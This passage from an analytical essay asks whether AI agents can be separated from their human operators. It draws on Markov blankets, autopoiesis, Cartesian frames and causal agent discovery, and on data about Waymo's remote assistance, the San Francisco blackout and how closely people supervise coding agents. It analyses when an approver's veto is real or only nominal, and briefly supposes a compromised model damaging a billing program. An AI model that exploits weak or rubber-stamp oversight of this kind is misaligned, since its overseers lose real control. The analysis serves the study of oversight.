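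Researchers also disagree about how common blankets are. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites mathematical work as proof that the probability of finding a blanket between a system's parts approaches 1 as the system gains more variables. These are "soft" blankets, which do not completely seal the inside from the outside. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions whether blankets arise so easily. It uses two standard models of systems out of equilibrium to challenge an original assumption of Friston's theory, that blankets emerge when inner and outer states have no direct connection. Every running computer is out of equilibrium, since it constantly takes in electricity and gives off heat.

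Neither result supports the claim that machines are inseparable from people. If almost every large system has a soft blanket, so does almost every machine, and so do many things that nobody considers autonomous. If blankets are rare, machines may lack them for reasons unrelated to their operators. Even on Kirchhoff and colleagues' account, which treats blankets as real, a cell keeps its own blanket when it becomes part of a body. An agent could likewise have its own boundary while belonging to a company that also has one.

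A system's surroundings affect how we classify it. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* proposes to define a type of object by how its blanket behaves over time, and acknowledges that this definition is specific to an environment. By that definition, the same software might be one type of object when an engineer answers its questions and another when she doesn't. This is a good reason to test an agent under the conditions in which people will use it.

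### Organisms that draw their own boundary

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela thought that some boundaries do not depend on an observer. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), they define an autopoietic, or self-producing, machine as a network of processes that produces its own components. Those components keep the network going and mark it off from its surroundings. A cell, for example, makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that makes those molecules. Maturana and Varela consider every living thing an autopoietic machine, and they call such machines autonomous because every change in them serves to maintain their own organisation.

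A car is different because processes independent of its operation made its parts. Maturana and Varela call such machines allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves. An observer sets the boundary of an allopoietic machine by deciding what to count as its inputs and outputs. This supports the engineers' view that a machine's boundary is a matter of choice, but only for machines that do not produce themselves.

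The boundary can also move outward. If a machine's output affects its later input through the environment, Maturana and Varela treat the machine and that environment as one larger machine. The overnight agent edits the billing program, runs it and reads the result, so by their account the larger machine would include the program. It would include the engineer only if the loop also ran through her, as it does when she reads the agent's report and sends new instructions.

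They also allow that an organism can be a component of a larger system "without any alteration in its autopoietic organization". For example, a farmer who uses bees to pollinate an orchard can treat the hive as a device with inputs and outputs, while each bee's body goes on producing itself as before. So something can serve a purpose within a larger system and still maintain its own boundary.

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, find autopoiesis too vague about what is closed, since many natural processes are cyclical. Water evaporates, falls as rain and flows back to the sea, but clouds and rivers do not maintain one another as organs do. Their own account relies on constraints, which affect a process without being changed by it over the relevant period. Blood vessels, for instance, channel the blood and stay practically the same while it passes,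 although the body has to renew them over the years.

A set of constraints is closed if each one depends directly on another in the set for its production or upkeep and helps to produce or maintain another. The set must also not split into two closed sets. Everything in the closed set belongs to the organism, and everything else belongs to its environment. The heart and lungs depend on each other but are not closed by themselves, because the closed system is the largest set of mutually dependent parts, which includes the other organs.

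Present machines do not meet this standard. For example, software that controls the cooling of its own data centre is part of a loop in which the software needs working chips, the chips need cooling, and the cooling needs the software. But the software only adjusts the pumps, and people outside the loop have to repair or replace pumps and chips that wear out. Montévil and Mossio remark in a footnote that a computer's components do not disintegrate when the machine is taken apart, whereas the parts of an organism depend on the whole for their existence. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, judge closure outside biology "highly unlikely", though they leave open that a symbiosis or an ecosystem might have it. Whether a whole industry of machines could close the loop by making its own parts is a separate engineering question.

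Montévil and Mossio argue that two systems can depend on each other and still have a boundary between them. Their example is a pair of cells that cannot live without each other, so that strictly only the pair is closed. They propose enlarging an imaginary volume step by step and counting how many dependencies each step adds. The count rises as the volume takes in the first cell, drops at its edge and rises again inside the second. Closure therefore comes in degrees, and the two cells can still be told apart. If someone did this for a data centre and its staff, the dependencies would cluster inside the technicians' bodies, and the machines between them would show very little closure.

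Closure is a poor measure of control. A defender of the inseparability claim could use the previous result to argue that a machine that does not produce its own boundary is separate only because people describe it that way, and this is a fair point about upkeep. But a caged bird has all the closure an organism can have, and its owner still decides where it lives and what it eats. An unmanned submarine has no closure, yet there may be weeks on a long mission when nobody can direct it.

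An interface does not by itself make a system inseparable from what lies beyond it. Montévil and Mossio insist that closure is not independence, since an organism constantly exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, and a cell whose membrane let nothing through would soon die. Simon's rooms are distinct units although heat leaks between them, and the sensor in the chain of three variables can serve as a blanket because it is an interface. To show that a machine is inseparable from its operators, someone would have to show that the operators' influence is too strong and too frequent to leave out, or that only a person could be on the other side of the interface.

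## How to tell where an agent ends and its environment begins

Measures of interaction don't capture a technician who could shut down an AI agent but never does. To include her, the boundary must be based on what each party could do. Researchers who study agents draw this kind of boundary. They define an agent as a system whose behaviour people can usefully explain by saying that it chooses actions for their effects.

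### The convention in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by rewarding it for results. At each step the agent observes a state of the environment and chooses an action, then receives a new state and a number called the reward. Researchers describe the environment by a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r if the agent takes action a in state s. By convention, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment.

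The boundary between an agent and its environment marks the limit of the agent's control, so it can fall inside a robot's or an animal's body. A robot's motors, joints and sensors usually lie outside the agent, because it can choose the voltage that goes to a motor but not how the motor responds. An animal's muscles and skeleton lie outside for the same reason. The reward also lies outside, even if a circuit inside the robot computes it, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set it at will would have no task. An agent may know how things outside the boundary work without controlling them, just as someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

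By convention, an agent's environment is everything it doesn't directly control. An agent that repairs a billing program overnight directly controls only which commands it sends, so its environment includes the files, the tests, the engineer and the chip it runs on. The engineer would be outside the agent even if she had to confirm every command, so the convention isn't evidence that the agent works without her.

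A designer also has to choose the level at which to describe an agent's actions. A driver's actions could be muscle movements, turns of the steering wheel, forces on the tyres or decisions about where to go, and each choice puts the boundary in a different place. In a complicated robot, one agent may make high-level decisions that another receives as part of its state. Choosing particular actions, states and rewards fixes the boundary. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can also change as an agent gains control and understanding. For example, a robot that cannot yet aim its arm can only observe where its hand ends up, but once it has practised, the designer could treat "put the hand there" as a single action.

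An operator fits this picture less well than a motor does, because the function p gives fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, while people change how they respond. If the engineer approves repairs more readily after ten good ones, the chance of approval depends on the agent's record as well as its latest proposal. A modeller can add her level of trust to the state or treat her as a second agent. The same problem arises when programs learn alongside one another, because each is a changing part of the others' environment.

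### Agents inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that no real agent has the clean boundary that such models assume. They compare Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his mind without having to think about himself. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a detailed model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can improve herself and other things can alter her.

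Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI resembles Alexei. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen so far, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in any computable environment, but no computer could run it. Demski and Garrabrant write that it would have to be made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that AIXI, as an embedded agent, fails in the ways people commonly claim. They focus on a variant that predicts its own actions and observations together as a single history.

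A simple problem shows what can go wrong when an agent reasons about itself as part of the world. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof of what each choice would bring. If it proves that taking the five brings more, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If it found a proof of the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing", it would take the five. The first half of the sentence would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the sentence would make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a sentence is true if provable, then the sentence is provable. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof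 and takes the five.

People handle such choices easily, although they too are part of the world they reason about. So the example shows a gap in the theory of choice rather than a flaw specific to machines. Alexei can treat his choice as an input from outside the game, but Emmy's choice is one more fact about her world, and no one has a fully satisfactory account of what she should suppose would happen if she chose differently.

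Copies make the boundary even harder to draw. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, each might reason as if its decision settled what both do, or only what it does itself. Demski and Garrabrant say the choice depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". This matters in practice for AI agents because companies routinely run many copies of a model.

Embeddedness gives the inseparability claim some support, because an embedded agent's environment can change its internal workings. An engineer can edit the overnight agent's instructions or replace its model, and the agent might damage its own files. But the argument doesn't require the environment to contain people. A robot on an uninhabited planet would still be embedded in Emmy's sense, since dust could alter its internal workings too.

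### Frames instead of boundaries

A model can still separate an agent from its environment without assuming that the separation is a basic feature of the world. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, do this with a generalised decision table. Let W be a set of possible outcomes. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns an outcome in W to every pair:

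A × E → W

In one example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, and the weather may be rainy, cloudy or sunny. The seaside road is worth 1, 5 or 7 to her, depending on the weather, and the highway is always worth 5. In a table of these values, the driver's options form the rows and the weather forms the columns.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents the division between agent and environment as one way of dividing up the world, and aims to make notions such as input and output depend less on where the line falls. *Boundaries vs Frames* distinguishes a boundary, which sorts objects into inside and outside, from a frame, which divides the possible states of the world into independent factors. Every boundary can become a frame, but some frames match no boundary. For example, a frame could count an employee's decisions about repairs as part of a company's options and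 leave her decisions about lunch in the environment. Asking whether she as a whole is part of the company would then be misleading, because only some of her choices are.

Garrabrant (2020) defines what it means for an agent to control something in the slides *Cartesian Frames*, which share their title with the later paper. Let S be a set of outcomes, such as all those where a repair happens.

- The agent can ensure S if it has an option that leads to an outcome in S whatever the environment does.
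- The agent can prevent S if it has an option that leads to an outcome outside S whatever the environment does.
- The agent controls S if it can do both.

### An approval example

Suppose the overnight agent's model can either propose a repair or hold, and an operator can approve or reject. The repair happens only if the model proposes it and the operator approves. With the model as the agent and the operator as its environment, the frame looks like this:

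| | Operator approves | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model proposes | Repair | No repair |
| Model holds | No repair | No repair |

The model cannot ensure a repair, because neither row contains only repairs, but it can prevent one by holding. The operator can likewise block a repair by rejecting it, but she cannot bring one about if the model proposes nothing.

The model and the operator can also be counted as a single agent. Their joint options are the four combinations of what each can do, only one of which leads to a repair. Garrabrant and colleagues treat options with identical outcomes as the same option, so the four combinations reduce to two, repairing the program or leaving it alone. Nothing in the environment affects the result, so the model and the operator together control whether the program is repaired.

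Suppose instead that the operator never rejects anything. The column for rejection disappears, leaving the model with one row that leads to a repair and one that doesn't, so the model alone controls whether the repair happens. Its table is identical to the reduced table for the model and operator together, so adding this operator to the agent gives the agent no new power.

| Agent | Environment | Can ensure a repair | Can prevent a repair |
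|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Operator who may approve or reject | No | Yes |
| Operator | Model that may propose or hold | No | Yes |
| Model and operator | Nothing that affects the result | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Operator who always approves | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Operator who always rejects | No | Yes, whatever it does |

A slightly richer example distinguishes a nominal operator from a predictable one. Suppose the model can propose a sound repair, propose a faulty repair, or hold. If the operator approves everything, the model can bring about any of the three results. If she reliably approves sound repairs and rejects faulty ones, her behaviour again fills only one column, and the model controls whether a sound repair happens, but no row leads to a faulty repair. She has no choices left in the table, yet she prevents an outcome the model could otherwise bring about. A nominal operator prevents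 nothing, so the company could replace her with a wire that passed every proposal through. It could replace the careful operator only with something that performed the same check, and the table would be the same whether a person or a program did the checking.

An operator who has approved every proposal so far may still have real control. An engineer who has approved a thousand sound repairs might reject the first dangerous one, and if so, the table needs a column for rejection. A frame includes what people could do as well as what they do, so it can include a technician's option to use the off switch even if the technician never uses it. But someone has to decide which unused options are real, and evidence about that may be hard to get.

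The definitions are also strict. If the operator rejects one proposal in a thousand at random, the model cannot ensure a repair, although it nearly always gets one. Garrabrant and colleagues list incorporating probabilities as future work. In practice, an engineer would want to know how likely a proposal is to succeed and would have to choose a cut-off probability.

Programmers now write software that divides control over an action among agents and an approver. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analyzing agent programs without running them, describes a program with two agents. A research agent can search the web and hand the task over to an operations agent, which can send emails through a tool set to require approval every time. When the research agent starts the task, an email goes out only if that agent hands the task over, the operations agent tries to send the message, and a person or program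 approves it. Any of the three can block the email, but even the two agents together can't ensure that it is sent. According to *AgentFlow*, an ordinary analysis of function calls and data can miss dependencies of this kind. Even an analysis that found the approval setting would not show whether the approver reads the emails.

A Cartesian frame shows what an agent could do, but not whether the thing in the agent's position is an agent. Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation that swaps a table's rows and columns. Swapping them in the driver's table makes the weather the agent, with rain, cloud and sunshine as its options. The math works just as well, even though the weather doesn't choose anything.

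### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The weather does not meet it, and neither does a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

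The paper illustrates the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, left becomes the better choice and a mouse that wants cheese switches. It should also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way.

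The full procedure applies the same idea to every variable in a model, changing how one works while holding the others fixed and recording whether any other variable starts to follow a different rule. Further experiments separate goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would stop caring how slippery the ice was, so position is only a means. The mouse would still care about the cheese even if nothing else depended on getting it, so cheese is a goal. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, it would have no reason to respond to any of these changes.

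Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct description under certain assumptions. For example, agents must respond optimally to every change, and experimenters must be able to make changes that agents can respond to. Neither condition reliably holds for real people or AI models. An agent that misunderstood the news about the cheese might carry on as before and look no different from the rock.

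### Model, operator and company

For a simple machine, the result depends on whether one includes the people who made it. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished program usually isn't, because its policy no longer changes.

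Kenton and colleagues call it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is some of the best support for Johnson and Verdicchio's view that an AI system includes its designers. However, it applies to the people who make the system rather than those who operate it, and the case for including the makers weakens as the machine does more of the adapting itself.

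An AI agent based on a language model is harder to classify than a thermostat. Suppose the engineer tells the overnight agent that the command it uses to install a repair now deletes customer records. A competent agent would stop using the command without being retrained. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because they can be told about such changes in ordinary language, and the same is now true of many AI models. A critic could reply that the model's policy has not changed, because it was always a fixed rule that takes the engineer's message as an input. Both descriptions are accurate. The policy stays the same if the modeller counts the message as one of the model's inputs, and it adapts if the modeller treats the message only as a way to inform the model of the change.

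The operator passes the test if whether she approves a change depends on what the change will do. For example, she would reject a repair if she were told it would double every customer's bill. An operator who would approve it anyway fails the test in this role, even though she makes real choices in the rest of her life. Kenton and colleagues write that people can be "almost perfectly agentic in some contexts, while manipulable like tools in others".

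They also examine a program whose decisions a person can override. The program's best policy depends on how the person overrides them. Similarly, if the overnight agent had information that its operator rejected long repairs, it would do better to propose short ones. Their diagram shows the person only as a chance event between the program's decision and its result, so the program is the only agent. A modeller studying the person's reasons would have to add her goals and decisions to the diagram.

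When a person and a robot share a goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake, though someone who thinks that autonomy belongs to people and machines together might welcome it. The case breaks one of the algorithm's assumptions, and they hope to correct the procedure so that it can tell partners apart. Currently, it cannot show whether an engineer and a model that share the goal of producing a working billing program are one agent or two.

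A company usually passes the test, as the firm that sets prices does. If a new law made the software company pay for every wrong bill, its managers would probably require stricter checks on the agent's repairs. The company can be an agent while the model and the operator inside it are agents too. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly describe a corporation as one agent that contains departments, which in turn contain individual employees. They call each part a subagent of the whole.

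The choice of level still matters, because a system can have more than one correct description but some descriptions are wrong. In a common reinforcement learning design, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to select actions. In a detailed description they are two agents, since the actor selects the actions that the critic rates highly and the critic tries to make its predictions accurate. In a coarser description they are one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions but reject a third, in which the critic is an agent and the actor is only a mechanism. Anyone who relied on the third would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence its reward.

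### Whether agency depends on the frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take a more radical position in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, by which they mean a set of prior commitments about what to count. They start with four conditions for agency, drawn largely from earlier work in cognitive science, and argue that each requires its own commitment.

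An agent must be an individual with a boundary, but most agents have several plausible boundaries. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person, depending on what she is doing with it. When a neural network learns to act, the agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers counted as part of the environment. The choice of boundary can affect things such as which policy is best.

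An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but when a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the ball causes the fall. Less obvious cases require a causal model, and for this Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents*. In that paper, Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer and its blueprint to show that the result of their test depends on which variables the model includes. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether the reading is correct, the test identifies the blueprint as the decision and a correct reading as the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller instead leaves out whether the reading is correct, the thermometer becomes the goal.

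The remaining conditions are that an agent has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Almost anything seems to have a goal if described generously enough. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling these out requires a principle about which goals are meaningful, such as whether assuming a goal helps explain the behaviour. Adaptation raises a similar problem. Whether a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive depends on whether adapting means changing the output or changing the rule. The same ambiguity arose over the engineer's message to the overnight agent.

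Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, with no formal proof and no mathematical definition of a frame, and say it is unclear which principles for choosing frames are defensible. Their conclusion is also broader than some of their premises. They claim that in some cases two plausible sets of variables lead to different answers about the source of an action, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. These claims don't show that plausible frames lead to different answers for every system. They could correctly reply that even an easy case needs a boundary before anyone can ask about it, but a boundary that every sensible observer would draw is hardly arbitrary.

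*Discovering Agents* is a partial reply, although Abel and colleagues cite it in support and Jonathan Richens co-wrote both papers. Kenton and colleagues agree that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables in the model, but they also give rules for choosing the variables. Each one should represent something the modeller cares about, and it should be clear how to measure and change it. Once the variables are chosen, experiments determine which are decisions and which are goals. Reference frames in physics are similar. A passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it from the train or from the platform, but there is a correct answer in each case.

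Frame-dependence doesn't support either side much in the dispute about separability. If a machine had no real agency because its agency depends on a frame, the same would be true of people, since the argument applies to Bohr's person with a stick as much as to a thermostat. Nor can someone show that a machine is an independent agent by choosing one convenient frame when others are just as plausible.

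### What a question fixes

In the approval example, an investigator can choose whom to count as the agent, which proposals to consider and how long a period to cover, though the purpose of the investigation usually narrows these choices. A security engineer who wants to know whether a compromised model alone could damage the billing program should treat the model as the agent and the operator as part of its environment. A customer who wants to know whether the company could have avoided a wrong bill should count the model, the operator and the managers together as the agent. The approval setting is part of the environment over a single night, but over a year it is one of the company's options because the company can change it.

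After that, the answers are matters of fact and don't depend on whether anyone calls the operator a supervisor or what they call the system. The model cannot ensure that a repair happens if the operator would reject it. If she would approve every proposal, she has no effective veto. Likewise, in the causal test, once the investigator has chosen the variables, it is a matter of fact whether the model changes its choices when their consequences change.

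People can go wrong by changing where they draw the agent's boundary in the middle of an argument. They might say that the model cannot carry out a repair without the operator, which places her outside the agent, and then that the system that carries out repairs includes her, which places her inside. Both statements may be true, and together they show that the pair can do something the model cannot do alone. They do not show that the model is inseparable from her, because a program might be able to perform the same check, or she might never reject anything. A company makes the opposite mistake when it credits its model with results that also required its staff. People can avoid both mistakes by keeping to one boundary and finding out what the operator would reject.

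## Whether deployed systems always have human operators

The second step of the case against full autonomy is the claim that the larger system around a machine always includes human operators. One can test this by counting the people who direct, supervise or can stop machines now in use. Driverless taxis are a good place to start, because US regulators and politicians have pressed the companies to explain what their remote staff do.

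### Remote staff at Waymo

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In an ambiguous situation, a car's software can send a request to a remote assistance agent, a person in an operations centre who replies with information or advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of agents on duty worldwide at about 70 in February 2026. The company also reported that its 3,000 vehicles were driving over four million miles and giving over 400,000 rides a week.

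That makes about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty, although many are parked or charging at any moment. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars average 20 miles per hour, about 1,200 are moving at once, or 17 per agent. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the fleet gives about 34 rides for each hour that an agent works. Even without pausing, an agent could give each ride less than two minutes of attention. The agents are too few to watch every car all the time, and Waymo says they don't try to.

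The ratio may have changed since February. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October, and the company may also have hired more agents.

A small staff doesn't prove that the cars rarely need help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Cruise, a rival then owned by General Motors, confirmed to CNBC in November 2023 that its cars started a remote session about every four or five miles. Each Waymo agent on duty covers about 340 miles of driving an hour. At Cruise's rate, each would receive 68 to 85 requests an hour, or one every 42 to 53 seconds. Waymo says an exchange typically lasts only seconds, so 70 agents might cope even at that rate.

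Waymo's cars may well need less help than that. The company wrote in its letter to Markey that better software had "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Nobody outside the company can check either statement without the underlying numbers.

Cruise's staffing figures also show how much the count depends on who is included. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 workers per vehicle, while Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles. Both figures could be right, because the Times was counting operations staff in general. Anyone who cites the Times figure as evidence that the cars had hidden drivers is counting maintainers as operators.

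### What remote staff may do

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and the six other companies answered Markey's questions in letters from February and March 2026. They described what their remote staff can do, and most also described what a vehicle does if the connection fails or nobody replies.

| Company | What remote staff may do | What the vehicle does without them |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
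| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | Moves to a safe position or stays in one |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not stated |
| Waymo | Give advice when the car requests it | Drives on until it finds a place to pull over |
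| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Pulls over |

A Tesla employee who drives a car remotely is plainly its operator, even if only for a few yards. Waymo has a tool that would let a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company says nobody has used it outside training. Apart from this tool, staff at the six companies other than Tesla only advise the vehicle, and the companies say its software will reject unsafe advice.

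A remote agent's advice can still determine what a car does. Markey's office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that examines transport accidents, into a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. The agent did not operate the brake or the wheel, but a correct answer would presumably have kept the car where it was, so the agent's choice mattered as much for that manoeuvre as a driver's would have. Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, and his office announced that he was preparing legislation.

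The kind of help that cars need also changes. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% now, because its software has become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. Motional didn't disclose the total number of interactions, so these figures show that remote workers' tasks changed within a few years, but not whether the cars need less help overall.

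### When the answers came late

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a human agent for confirmation and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service, that these requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Some cars stood at dark intersections until an agent responded. The company suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

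A ratio of 43 vehicles per agent works well when cars need help at different times. But if all 829 Waymos operating in the affected area that day had requested help at the same moment, and 70 agents had each taken 30 seconds per answer, the last car would have waited about six minutes in the road.

In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo stressed that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In its filing, Waymo adds that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 p.m., and that over 96% of these ended with the car driving on. Some of those cars may have driven on only after an agent replied, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often the cars solved the problem alone. Not all 1,593 stops were failures, because some were due to congestion and other ordinary delays. Waymo notes that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether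 the car needed remote help.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the same evening. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, averaging five minutes each, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. At the electrical substation where the outage began, firefighters had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic before more fire engines could get through.

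For a few minutes, those firefighters were the car's operators. Waymo didn't employ them, so a count of its remote staff wouldn't include them. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that city officials and Waymo later agreed the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

The blackout is some of the best evidence for the inseparability claim. The companies told Markey what their vehicles do when a connection fails, but in San Francisco many of the requests got through and then waited in a queue. A car that waits for an answer depends on a person much more than one that pulls over without an answer. The trouble also spread between cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some driverless taxis were blocking others, so particular cars might have to be moved first. Such a jam is hard to clear for anyone who treats each car as independent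 rather than as part of a broader system.

However, the cars waited because Waymo had designed them to. It had adopted the confirmation requests as a precaution when it was first deploying the cars, and after the blackout it began giving them information about regional outages so that they would send fewer requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. If he is right, the fleet needed more people that evening than Waymo had provided, but the need came from a policy the company could change.

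### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

No regulator collects comparable figures for AI agents, so it helps to begin with what a person supervising one might do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role, from the least autonomous agent to the most. For the agent that repairs a billing program, the roles would look like this:

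- **Operator:** The engineer plans the repair and makes the decisions. The agent suggests code or summarises a file when she wants help.
- **Collaborator:** She and the agent divide the work and do their parts in parallel. She can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- **Consultant:** The agent plans and carries out the repair, and consults her about preferences or facts that she knows better. She can ask for changes but may have no means of taking over.
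- **Approver:** The agent contacts her only when it cannot go on without her, for instance because it needs a password or her consent to a risky step.
- **Observer:** She can read a log of what the agent does but cannot give it any input. Her only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything down.

Feng and colleagues use "operator" only for the most hands-on of their five roles. If an operator is any person currently in control, all five roles qualify, including an observer near enough to the switch to use it. Their highest level, a "fully autonomous" agent with only an observer, is therefore compatible with the claim that every system has a human operator.

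The user doesn't have to be human. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, and give the example of a chatbot that becomes a specialised agent's user by passing it a medical question. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) also allows the user who sets a system's tasks to be a machine. A human user may have little control. In Molina's example of a self-driving car, the user is the passenger, who chooses the destination but not how the car gets there. When the car drives empty to its next pickup, it has no user of this kind.

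Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. The engineer's agent could have the same model and tools in all five cases, so whether an agent has an approver doesn't show whether it needs one. The Defense Science Board's complaint that a single level hides differences between functions also applies here, since the engineer might approve every email the agent sends but only observe its edits.

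One proposed test of how much help an agent needs starts by running it on a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches a chosen pass rate, it belongs at the top level. If it doesn't, the testers add a little more involvement in each round, beginning with simple approvals, until it succeeds. This shows the least help the agent needs to do the work, whereas counting Waymo's staff measures how much help the company has decided to make available.

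### How closely people supervise agents

In February 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. A typical stretch of work, from a user's message to the point where the agent stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretch in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for new users.

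Experienced users were thus moving away from approving each step while still supervising. They intervened about once in every eleven stretches of work and were probably choosing when to do so, whereas someone who must approve every step soon stops reading. The figures come from Anthropic's analysis of its own customers, and they can't show how many of the users who didn't interrupt were still looking at the screen.

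In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The word suggests more independence than the measurements support, because humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Claude was not fully autonomous on any part of the work that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

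OpenAI reported the same month that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. The rest succeeded without any, so agents sometimes did half a day's work or more without help after the start, though someone may still have been watching. The figure leaves out tasks that failed, including those that failed because no one stepped in. Both companies sell agents, so they have reasons to look both capable and in control.

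The number of human operators is clearer in Jarred Sumner's July 2026 port of Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript code. A port is a rewrite of a program in another language or for another kind of machine. Sumner says one engineer supervised the about 50 workflows that did the port, each a series of tasks carried out by AI agents.

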